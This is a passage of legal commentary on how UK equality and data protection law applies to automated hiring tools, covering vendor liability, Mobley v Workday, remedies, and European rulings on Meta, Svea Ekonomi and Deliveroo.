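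Under the new Article 22A, a decision is wholly automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it, according to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*. Rejecting a job applicant would normally be significant enough for the rules to apply. The employer must then give the applicant information about the decision and allow her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. For an applicant who mainly wants the interview, a human review may be more useful than a tribunal claim, because it is free and could happen while the job is still open.

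The stricter restrictions now apply only to significant decisions based entirely or partly on special category data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. Sex is not in that category, so a tool that disadvantages women will often come under the looser rules. But an employer can trigger the stricter rules unintentionally, for example if an applicant's CV attributes a career gap to cancer treatment and the tool uses that health data.

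The ICO is updating its guidance to reflect these changes. It consulted on a draft from 31 March to 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* calls the draft "relatively dense", partly because it has to cover both sets of rules. Boys & Maughan's *ICO Updates Guidance on the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* reports that all of the Act's data protection provisions have been in force since 19 June 2026. One requires organisations to have a complaints procedure, so an applicant who gets an inadequate reply can complain to the employer before going to the ICO.

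An employer may argue that a recruiter made the real decision and that the rules on automated decisions therefore do not apply. That argument can help a discrimination claimant, because if the recruiter did decide, the employer should be able to name her and produce her notes. If the records show that she approved 1,670 rejections in ten minutes, the tribunal will have good evidence that the decisions were automated.

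Once a claim has begun, the tribunal can order the employer to disclose relevant documents, which is the most promising way to obtain the selection rates. It can make similar orders against other people in Great Britain, but that may not help if the vendor and its records are in California. The claimant can obtain these orders only after starting the case, so she may have to name her PCP and defeat an application to strike out the claim with little more evidence than the response to her access request.

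### The employer's responsibility for software it did not write

The employer is the obvious party for the claimant to sue. Section 19 covers whoever applies the PCP, and an employer does so when it uses a tool to choose applicants. Kelly-Lyth argues that it makes no difference whether the employer developed, bought or licensed the software. The employer also has no defence merely because everyone involved acted properly.

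Other legal systems may have more trouble with this. Kelly-Lyth notes that direct discrimination in Australian law requires a "person" to treat someone in a discriminatory way, and that a decision made without human input may not meet that requirement. Ljupcho Grozdanovski has proposed that employers should have a defence in EU law where no human agency was involved. Kelly-Lyth warns that this defence would bring in questions like those courts ask when they hold employers liable for their staff. It would also encourage employers to remove the human reviewer, which applicants would usually strongly oppose.

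Part 8 of the Equality Act extends liability to acts by other people. Section 109 treats anything an employee does in the course of employment, or an agent does with the employer's authority, as done by the employer too. The employer's knowledge and approval are irrelevant, so it cannot argue in its defence that it did not know the model marked applicants down for career gaps.

An employer has a defence under section 109 if it took all reasonable steps to prevent what an employee did. The defence does not cover the acts of agents or cases where the employer itself applied the PCP. Careful checks on a vendor may therefore help an employer justify using the tool, but they are not a separate defence.

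### When the vendor is liable as well

A claimant may also want to sue the vendor, which understands the model better than the employer and may have more money. Section 110 makes an agent personally liable for anything it does that amounts to a breach of the Act by the employer. Sections 109 to 112 do not define "agent", but a vendor that hosts the tool, scores each application and sends rejections in the employer's name looks much more like an agent than a company that sells a program for the employer to run itself.

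The vendor's liability under section 110 depends on the employer's, so if the employer can justify the tool, the vendor has done nothing unlawful as its agent. The vendor also has a defence if it reasonably relied on the employer's statement that the act was lawful. A standard contract clause would be a weak basis for reliance if the vendor knew far more about the model than the employer did.

There is little authority on personal liability for indirect discrimination. Kelly-Lyth cites *Murray v Maclay Murray & Spens*, where the Employment Appeal Tribunal recorded that counsel knew of no such cases. The tribunal thought an employee who had no choice about applying a PCP was unlikely to be liable, because the employer had created it. By that reasoning, a vendor that only ran its client's settings would have a good argument against liability, but a vendor that designed the scoring would not.

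Section 112 forbids a person to help another "knowingly" to break the Act. It could cover a vendor that only supplied the software, because the helper need not be an agent. Knowledge is hard to prove, however. A vendor that has seen the selection rates of 13% and 20% knows that women are at a disadvantage, but the employer breaks the Act only if it cannot justify the tool, and the vendor may honestly believe that the employer can. The claimant's best case would be against a vendor that had a fairer model of nearly equal accuracy and kept quiet about it, because that vendor would know the disadvantage was avoidable.

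Section 111 forbids a person to instruct, cause or induce another to discriminate. It applies only if the first person is in a position to discriminate unlawfully against the second. An employer that tells its staff to reject women meets this condition more clearly than a software company dealing with a client. Companies that find work for people or supply staff to employers have separate duties under section 55, which might cover a vendor that searches its own database for candidates.

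### *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known lawsuit over screening software is against a vendor. In February 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, an American company whose recruitment tools many employers use, alleging discrimination by age, race and disability. According to HR Dive, he said he had applied for over 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used those tools.

Workday argued that it was not the employer. The court rejected the claim that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. But according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because it was plausible that they had delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting candidates or moving them forward.

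In May 2025 the court conditionally certified the age claim as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 or over. Mobley had sufficiently alleged a unified policy of using Workday's recommendation system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The court described conditional certification as a low bar and did not decide whether anyone had suffered discrimination.

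Much later in the case, on 12 November 2025, Mobley asked to add three plaintiffs and claims of sex discrimination under federal and Californian law. The court allowed the late amendment, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin held that the federal age discrimination statute protects job applicants, as HR Dive reported, but dismissed some of the state claims with permission to correct them. In June she let the corrected Californian claims proceed. She struck out an allegation that Workday was liable as an employer for its own hiring, because the plaintiffs had not pleaded it earlier and the court had not authorised it, according to Duane Morris.

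On 6 July 2026 the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age discrimination ruling, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. None of the dismissals that HR Dive and Duane Morris describe concerned the federal sex claim. The court had not yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone, and Workday denies that they do. A spokesperson said in ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* that the tools look only at job qualifications and that customers keep full control of hiring.

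The court also refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data. A claimant can therefore win the right to sue the vendor and still lack the figures needed to prove disadvantage, if those figures belong to the employers. A British claimant who sues the vendor may still have to seek disclosure from the employer.

A British version of the case would also be harder to run on Mobley's scale. Section 110 ties an agent's liability to a breach by each employer, and each employer could try to justify the tool for its own jobs, since a tool might be a good predictor for one employer and useless for another. Employment tribunals can hear claims together, as they did for the 49 employees in *Essop*, but they have no equivalent of the American class action, in which one applicant could represent everyone the tool rejected.

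### Time limits and the wait for a hearing

The time limit for bringing a discrimination claim has increased from three months to six for acts that happened on or after 1 October 2026, according to Thompsons' *Employment Tribunal Time Limits to Increase*. didlaw's *Extending time limits from three months to six months* (2026) attributes the change to the Employment Rights Act 2025. An applicant whom a tool rejected on 30 September 2026 therefore has until 29 December to claim, but one rejected the next day has until 31 March 2027. Claimants must normally try conciliation first, which can last up to 12 weeks and can extend both deadlines.

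The longer limit matters for screening tools because the claimant needs time to find out what happened. If the employer took the full three months to answer a complex access request, the old limit could expire before she saw her score. A tribunal can accept a late claim if it considers this just and equitable, and a woman who learned only after a year that software had rejected her would have a reasonable argument for an extension, but it would be risky to delay a claim in the hope of getting one.

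She will then probably wait much longer for a decision. The Discrimination Law Association's *DLA Briefings vol 86* (2025) reported waits of up to a year for a one-hour case management hearing and often up to three years for complex discrimination cases. In March 2026, *DLA Briefings vol 87* described an "unprecedented backlog".

A vendor that retrains its model every month would replace it 36 times in three years. If nobody keeps the old versions, the parties cannot rescore the claimant's application without the career gap or check what an alternative model would have done. Her first letter should therefore ask the employer and the vendor to preserve the version used to reject her, its settings, and the other applicants' scores. An employer that ignores this request may damage its defence, because it has to prove justification.

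### Compensation for discrimination nobody intended

If she wins, section 124 of the *Equality Act 2010* lets the tribunal declare the parties' rights, order compensation and recommend steps for the employer to take. If the employer shows that it did not intend to discriminate against her when it applied the PCP, as will usually be the case with a screening tool, the tribunal must consider a declaration or a recommendation before it orders compensation.

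Mr Wisbey challenged this rule in the Court of Appeal. His barristers argued that it added a hurdle to compensation, contrary to EU and human rights law, according to the judgment published by The National Archives. The court rejected the challenge in 2021. Moore Barlow's *Unintentional indirect discrimination* explains that the court found nothing in section 124 that gives one remedy priority over another or discourages tribunals from awarding compensation. A tribunal must consider the other remedies first, but it can still award compensation.

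The compensation may be small. In the invented example, 70 of the 870 rejected women, or about 8%, would have got through if women had passed at the men's rate. About 20% of the women who got through received job offers, so the claimant lost about a 1.6% chance of getting the job. If the job would have been worth an extra £20,000 to her and a tribunal valued her loss as a lost chance, that loss would be about £320. If she could prove that the tool would have put her through without the deduction for career gaps, her chance would rise to about 20% and her loss to £4,000. The tribunal could add compensation for injury to feelings.

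The tribunal has little power to protect later applicants. Since October 2015 it has been able to recommend only steps that reduce the harmful effect on the claimant herself. It could recommend that a recruiter reconsider her application, and could increase her compensation if the employer failed to comply without a reasonable excuse. It could not use this power to make the employer retrain the model to benefit other women. An employer that loses would still be foolish to keep the tool unchanged, because other women could challenge the same PCP and the employer could no longer easily say that it did not know about the disadvantage.

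### The Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Manjang case

Each side normally pays its own costs in an employment tribunal, so even a successful claimant could lose money after hiring a statistician. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), established by the *Equality Act 2006*, can help by funding a claim. It can also investigate an organisation it suspects of unlawful discrimination, require it to hand over information, and serve a notice requiring it to produce an action plan. Under section 111 of the 2010 Act, the EHRC can bring its own proceedings against someone who instructs, causes or induces discrimination.

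The Commission and the App Drivers and Couriers Union paid for the case of Pa Edrissa Manjang, the courier who challenged Uber Eats over its facial recognition checks, according to the EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. Uber Eats removed him from the platform in 2021 and told him it had found "continued mismatches" in his photographs, according to his solicitors, Bates Wells. In October that year he claimed indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation.

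Uber Eats settled in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum. It did not admit liability, according to the EHRC's *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights*. Moss describes the technology as ethnically biased, but no tribunal made that finding. Manjang got his account back and was still working for Uber Eats when the case settled, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*.

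He had some advantages that a rejected job applicant would lack. Uber Eats told him that a facial check was the problem, so he knew there was technology to challenge. He had also lost work he was already doing, and a union and a public body supported him. Even so, the case was still at a preliminary stage after almost two and a half years. The settlement was a good result for him, but it gave other claimants no precedent and no figures about the software.

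The Commission's power to require information may be more useful than its power to fund claims. The Commission could investigate one widely used tool and obtain selection rates from many employers at once, which is not possible through an access request or an individual claim. But it would first need grounds for suspicion, which applicants who have only a rejection email can rarely provide.

### Kelly-Lyth's case for publishing the figures

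Kelly-Lyth thinks enforcement is a bigger problem than the definitions of discrimination. She points out that automation can make discrimination easier to measure, since software can record every score, but also makes it harder for the victim to notice. She plays down the problem of "black box" models whose developers cannot explain them, partly because it is unclear how common they are in employment.

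Her first proposals are for judges. Besides treating a refusal to disclose as evidence, they could read discrimination law together with data protection law, as Grozdanovski suggests, and build on the right to contest an automated decision. She accepts that this would not be enough, partly because many employers treat a score as only one of several factors.

She therefore wants legislation requiring employers to publish information about their tools, through impact assessments, in a fixed format and standard. Applicants, unions and public bodies could then compare employers. In 2023 she found that no EU proposal required this. The draft AI Act required documentation but did not give job applicants access to it, and the draft directive on platform work gave information about algorithms to platform workers but not to applicants.

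Publishing how many women and men a tool scored, and how many of each it put through, is the right remedy for the gap that *Efobi* leaves. Those figures would often be enough for a prima facie case, whereas a long technical description of the model would not. British employers with at least 250 staff already publish their gender pay gaps, so there is a precedent for this kind of disclosure.

An average across clients or jobs can hide a disadvantage or create a false one, so employers would need to report results by type of job and by version of the tool. They would also need to combine vacancies with few applicants so that nobody could identify an individual, and to collect reliable data on applicants' sex.

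Publishing an unfavourable figure would invite some claims from people whom the tool had treated fairly. However, a gap only obliges the employer to justify its tool, and an employer that has tested it properly should be able to produce the evidence. The greater risk is that a duty to publish would push some employers into an unlawful fix, such as separate cut-offs for women and men, so Parliament would need to pair the duty with guidance on lawful corrections. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has already treated monitoring an algorithm for discrimination as a duty, without legislation of this kind.

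Published selection rates would be much less useful in a direct discrimination claim. A tool can put through equal shares of women and men and still reject a particular woman because her CV mentions maternity leave. To prove that, somebody has to rerun her application with those words removed. A tribunal could order the employer to disclose the result of such a test if one existed, but a right to have the test done would protect applicants better.

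## Decisions by courts and equality bodies on algorithms in Europe

A claimant who cannot obtain a company's records can sometimes gather evidence by testing its system from the outside. The campaign group Global Witness did this with job advertisements on Facebook, and equality bodies in the Netherlands and France later found that Facebook's system indirectly discriminated by sex. Before those findings, a Finnish tribunal had ruled against the use of a credit score, and an Italian court had ruled against a ranking of delivery riders.

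None of these decisions binds a British tribunal, and none concerns a tool that scores job applicants. But in 2025 Sargeant and Magnusson found no reported UK judgment on a comparable system, so a tribunal has to look abroad to see how others have applied similar tests to an algorithm.

### Who sees a job advertisement on Facebook

An employer that advertises on Facebook can let Facebook's software decide who sees the ad. In 2021 Global Witness posted real job ads in the UK without targeting women or men, and recorded the sex of the people who saw them. The last two columns of the table add a calculation of what the results mean for two possible audiences.

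| Job | Who saw the advertisement | If half the potential audience were men | If 60% were men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 96% men | Men 24 times as likely to see it | Men 16 times |
| Nursery nurse | 95% women | Women 19 times as likely | Women 28.5 times |
| Pilot | 75% men | Men 3 times as likely | Men 2 times |
| Psychologist | 77% women | Women 3.3 times as likely | Women 5 times |

The calculation is necessary because section 19 of the Equality Act requires comparing what happened to the women and the men in the pool, and Global Witness's percentages describe only the people who saw each advertisement. The make-up of the audience could not plausibly explain the result for mechanics, but the result for pilots depends more on it.

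Women were at a disadvantage for the mechanic and pilot jobs, and men for the other two. These differences would partly cancel out across all four advertisements, so a British claimant should identify the practice as Facebook's distribution of a particular advertisement rather than of job advertisements in general.

Facebook's algorithm learns from what users click on, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. This could turn a small difference in interest into a large difference in who sees a job advertisement. Suppose the software shows an advertisement to 500 men and 500 women, and 15 of the men and 10 of the women click on it, so women make up 40% of those who click. If the software then tries to get the most clicks and uses sex to predict who will click, it will show the advertisement almost entirely to men.

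According to theHRDIRECTOR's *International NGO alleges Facebook is using discriminatory algorithms to promote job adverts*, Global Witness asked the EHRC to open a formal investigation. It also complained to the Information Commissioner. Facebook replied that it was considering changes to its system in Europe, BusinessLIVE's *Facebook targets ads along gender lines, Global Witness asserts* (2021) reported. Neither regulator is known to have ruled on the complaint.

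Global Witness tested Facebook's advertising system again in 2022 and 2023, in the UK and five other countries. Across these countries, men made up 90.9% of the people who saw advertisements for jobs such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of those who saw advertisements for jobs such as preschool teacher. The figures came from Facebook's own Ad Manager, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

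### The Dutch opinion on Meta

In 2023 Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights about Meta, Facebook's owner. According to the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, women were 97% of those who saw advertisements for receptionists in the Netherlands, and men were 96% of those who saw advertisements for mechanics.

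In Opinion 2025-17 of 18 February 2025, the Institute found indirect sex discrimination by Meta Platforms Ireland, which manages Facebook's advertising in Europe. Prakken d'Oliveira explain that the Institute treated showing job advertisements to users as a service, so Meta itself had to comply with Dutch equal treatment law. As in *Mobley v. Workday*, the complainants brought their case against the company that ran the software rather than the employers that used it.

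The Institute held that Global Witness's research raised a presumption of indirect discrimination, which shifted the burden of proof to Meta. Meta accepted that a user's sex could be one of the algorithm's data points and did not disprove that this could promote stereotyping, according to Dotto in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. The complainants therefore won without having to explain how the algorithm worked.

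The Institute also held that Meta had a duty of care, based on the public interest that equal treatment law serves. This duty required Meta to monitor and investigate how far its advertising algorithm produced stereotyping, and then take measures to neutralise it. Meta had not shown that it did so. Under such a duty, a company does not benefit from leaving its system untested. The Institute had taken a similar position in 2023, when it told the dating app Breeze to correct its algorithm.

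Meta responded publicly to the complaints by saying that it does not let advertisers target job advertisements by sex. It applies this restriction in the United States, Canada and more than 40 European countries and territories. But Global Witness had not targeted either sex, so the restriction does not explain why men and women were shown advertisements for such different jobs. The difference arose when Facebook's software selected the viewers, after Global Witness had made its choices.

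The opinion is not legally binding. Dotto reports that a court would have to consider it if the dispute went further, and that a Dutch lawyer, Anton Ekker, thought it could lead to fines from the data protection regulator or orders to change particular algorithms. Meta declined to comment.

### The French decision and Meta's response

On 10 October 2025, France's Défenseur des droits, an independent public body that handles discrimination complaints, also found that Facebook's system for job ads was indirectly discriminatory. It found that the system treated users "differently because of their gender", according to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. The French women's organisation Fondation des Femmes had joined the campaign against the system.

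A British lawyer would find that combination odd, since treating users differently because of their sex sounds like direct discrimination, which Meta could not justify in Britain. If two users had identical histories and Facebook withheld an advertisement from one because she was a woman, that would be direct discrimination. Meta's admission about its data shows that this is possible, but to prove it somebody would have to change the recorded sex on a profile and see whether the advertisements changed. A British claimant should therefore plead both direct and indirect discrimination.

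The French decision is not binding either. It recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make sure that job advertisements are distributed without discrimination, and gave them three months to report what they had done, according to LexisNexis' fuller copy of *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported that Meta publicly rejected the decision in early November 2025 and said it was assessing its options.

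Meta had already modified its algorithm for housing, job and credit advertisements in the United States after lawsuits there. Dotto reports that Global Witness thought it "outrageous" that Meta had not made the same changes worldwide. In a British case, a claimant could cite the American version as a possible less discriminatory alternative. Meta would then have to explain why that version was unsuitable in Britain, and would find it hard to argue that it did not know how to build an alternative.

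The alternative might reduce clicks. In the click example, showing the next 1,000 advertisements only to men would produce about 30 clicks, while dividing them equally between men and women would produce about 25. Meta could argue that losing a sixth of the clicks harms the employers that pay for them. But employers want suitable recruits, and clicks are only a rough guide to whether an advertisement attracts them. A tribunal would also have to weigh the five lost clicks against keeping nearly all women from hearing about the job.

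### Credit scores based on other people's records

The Finnish case began in July 2015, when a man tried to buy building materials online on credit and the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused him. He was in his thirties, spoke Finnish and lived in a sparsely populated rural area. Neither the company's records nor the national credit file showed that he had ever defaulted. The company had not asked about his income.

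The lender relied instead on a score from an outside provider. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* explains that the scoring system calculated what percentage of people in various groups had poor credit records and awarded points accordingly. Men received fewer points than women because they default more often, and Finnish speakers received fewer than Swedish speakers. Age and place of residence also affected the score. The man would have got the credit if he had been a woman or if his first language had been Swedish.

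The company first told him that it did not have to give reasons, and later that the score came from statistical methods that might not match his circumstances. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year and took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which ruled against the company on 21 March 2018.

The company argued that its treatment of applicants had an acceptable objective and that its methods were proportionate, a defence with the same structure as objective justification in Britain. The tribunal accepted the objective. Lending is a business, and a lender may check whether customers can repay.

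The tribunal rejected the method. In the passages that Sargeant and Magnusson quote, it held that assessing creditworthiness means assessing the individual's own credit behaviour, history, income and assets, and that a lender may not base its decision solely on a model built from "the behaviour and characteristics of others". For example, if 8% of men and 5% of women have poor credit records, a lender that refuses anyone whose group has a rate above 6% will refuse every man, including the 92% who don't have poor records.

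The tribunal also examined the features one by one:

- Place of residence failed for lack of evidence. The company had not shown that general data about an area proved anything about whether one resident could repay.
- First language failed because using it would in practice separate people along ethnic lines, without a compelling reason.
- Age was not acceptable here, though the tribunal thought it might be relevant to young people with little credit history.
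- Sex failed because EU law already prohibited its use as an actuarial factor in financial services.

AlgorithmWatch reads the decision narrowly, as allowing a lender to use a score that includes the person's own credit history. On this reading, if the person has no credit history, the lender may calculate a score but not decide on that score alone. Taken literally, the objection to judging people by the behaviour of others would rule out every statistical model, since even a lender that uses income relies on how earlier borrowers with similar incomes behaved.

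The narrower reading makes more sense, but it does not settle the hardest cases in recruitment, such as those involving career gaps. A work test measures what the applicant herself can do, while her postcode mostly describes her neighbours. A career gap falls between the two because it is part of her own history, but the employer can infer something about her work from it only if people with gaps generally perform differently and she resembles them.

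Sargeant and Magnusson use the case to illustrate their idea of estimation error. This works well for place of residence, where the company had no evidence of a true connection with repayment, but less well for sex. They suggest that the legal ban means sex should not be part of the true process that produces defaults. But the ban does not affect whether men default more often. If they do, a model that predicts more defaults among men may be both accurate and unlawful.

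The Finnish decision had much more force than the two about Meta. The tribunal prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000, payable if the company did not change its policy within six months, according to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021). The company objected that no outside body should be able to set its lending criteria and said it would appeal, but it did not, and the decision became final. Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman separately ordered the company to tell the man the logic behind its automated decisions, according to the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*.

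### Deliveroo's ranking of riders in Bologna

The Italian case is the only one of the four in which a company used the algorithm to allocate work. Three trade unions sued Deliveroo in December 2019 over how its riders booked shifts. The Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza Bologna* sets out the unions' account. Deliveroo scored each rider on reliability and participation, using the previous 14 days of booked sessions. Riders with the best scores could book the coming week's sessions from 11:00 on Mondays, while others had to wait until 15:00 or 17:00, when fewer sessions were left.

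According to the unions, a rider lost points by cancelling less than 24 hours before a session or by failing to log on in the delivery area within 15 minutes of its start. The system penalised riders in the same way whether they had overslept, gone on strike, fallen ill or had to look after a child. The unions also said that Deliveroo had introduced priority booking when riders began to organise strikes.

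Deliveroo replied that riders could work without booking a session and could cancel a booked session right up to its start without harming their statistics. It also told the court that Frank, the name commentators often give to the ranking algorithm, only assigned orders and had nothing to do with the statistics.

Deliveroo had also stopped using the ranking on 2 November 2020, a few weeks before the final hearing, and argued that the court no longer had anything to decide. The judge, Chiara Zompì, disagreed because the unions wanted a declaration and damages as well as a change to the system, and Deliveroo still denied that the ranking had been discriminatory. A British employer that stops using a screening tool would be in a similar position, because applicants it has already rejected could still seek compensation.

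On 31 December 2020 the court ruled for the unions and ordered Deliveroo to pay them damages. According to an Italian commentary by Fava, the court found the algorithm discriminatory because it could penalise riders who were absent to strike or for other reasons that deserved protection. Italian lawyers have debated how to classify this discrimination. *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021) asks whether it was direct or indirect, and describes the ruling as probably the first by a court in Europe on algorithmic discrimination. Carinci, in *Tutela contro le discriminazioni e intelligenza artificiale nell'ordinamento italiano*, treats it as direct discrimination on trade union grounds.

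The strike claim would not fit the Equality Act. The Italian judge relied on a ruling that "personal convictions" include trade union membership, whereas British law protects union members mainly through separate legislation. The childcare complaint fits much better, because a British claimant could challenge the practice of deducting points for missed sessions whatever the reason, and rely on *Dobson* to show that the practice is harder on women because of childcare.

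Deliveroo's ranking was a problem because it treated all absences alike, and the same reasoning applies to a screening tool that deducts points for every career gap. An employer could excuse gaps for childcare, for men as well as women. But many CVs do not explain gaps, and asking for the reason may reveal illness or other sensitive information, so dropping the deduction would often be simpler.

### How the decisions compare with the British test

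The table shows what decided each case.

| Decision | Practice | Evidence of disadvantage | Deciding point | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Meta | Software chooses who sees job advertisements | Test advertisements | Meta did not rebut the presumption or show that it monitored | Opinion, not binding |
| France, Meta | The same | Complaints based on test advertisements | The system distributed jobs differently by sex | Recommendations, not binding |
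| Finland, Svea Ekonomi | Credit score built from group averages | The man would have passed as a woman or a Swedish speaker | Aim accepted, method rejected | Binding prohibition, conditional fine |
| Italy, Deliveroo | Lower priority after missed sessions | How the ranking worked | It ignored protected reasons for absence | Court order, damages |

A British tribunal could easily find a provision, criterion or practice (PCP) in any of these cases, since each company applied a standing procedure to everyone. It could also accept each kind of evidence, because *Essop* allows a claimant to prove disadvantage with statistics even if nobody can explain the disparity, and *Dobson* allows proof without statistics.

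Global Witness's method is probably the most useful one for a British claimant. Under *Efobi*, she has to prove facts that call for an explanation before the employer has to give one, and an outside experiment could provide those facts. Such an experiment is easier to run on an advertising platform, which shows each advertiser who saw its advertisement, than on a screening tool. A tester might have to send a screening tool hundreds of invented applications and would see only acceptances and rejections.

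Section 19 also requires the claimant to have suffered the disadvantage herself. Organisations brought the Dutch complaint and the Italian case, so neither depended on one person's rejection. A British woman who never saw a mechanic's job advertised on Facebook would struggle to discover that she had missed it. If she found out, she might sue the employer over its recruitment arrangements in an employment tribunal, or sue Meta as a service provider in the county court (the sheriff court in Scotland). The EHRC is better placed than she is to investigate a platform.

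The Equality Act places no direct equivalent of the Dutch duty to monitor on private employers. Public authorities must have due regard to equality, and in *Bridges* (2020) the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by never checking whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. A private employer that fails to monitor does not breach the Act by that failure alone, but it will find justification harder to prove. A tribunal could reach much the same result as the Dutch Institute by holding that an employer with no figures has not met its burden of proof.

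The Finnish decision needs the most care because its reasoning about aims and proportionality resembles the test for justifying indirect discrimination. Equinet reports that the tribunal classified the case as direct multiple discrimination. Finnish law let the company try to justify direct discrimination, but British law would not have done so for sex. Under *James*, it would be enough for direct discrimination that the man would have got the credit if he had been a woman. A British tribunal would therefore not have considered whether lending on group statistics was proportionate. The finding about combined grounds would not apply in Britain either, because the British provision on combined discrimination is not in force.

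The part of the Finnish decision about place of residence is more useful. Place of residence is not a protected characteristic in Britain, so a tribunal would assess a screening tool's use of postcodes under section 19 if it put women at a disadvantage. The Finnish tribunal asked for evidence that the feature showed something about the individual's ability to repay. A British tribunal could ask an employer for the same kind of evidence about an applicant's ability to do the job. This supports Kelly-Lyth's view that employers should have to explain the features their models use, at least when a claimant challenges a particular feature.

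The Finnish tribunal could stop the company from using its scoring method on anyone. An employment tribunal that adopted the same reasoning would not have that power over an employer's screening tool.
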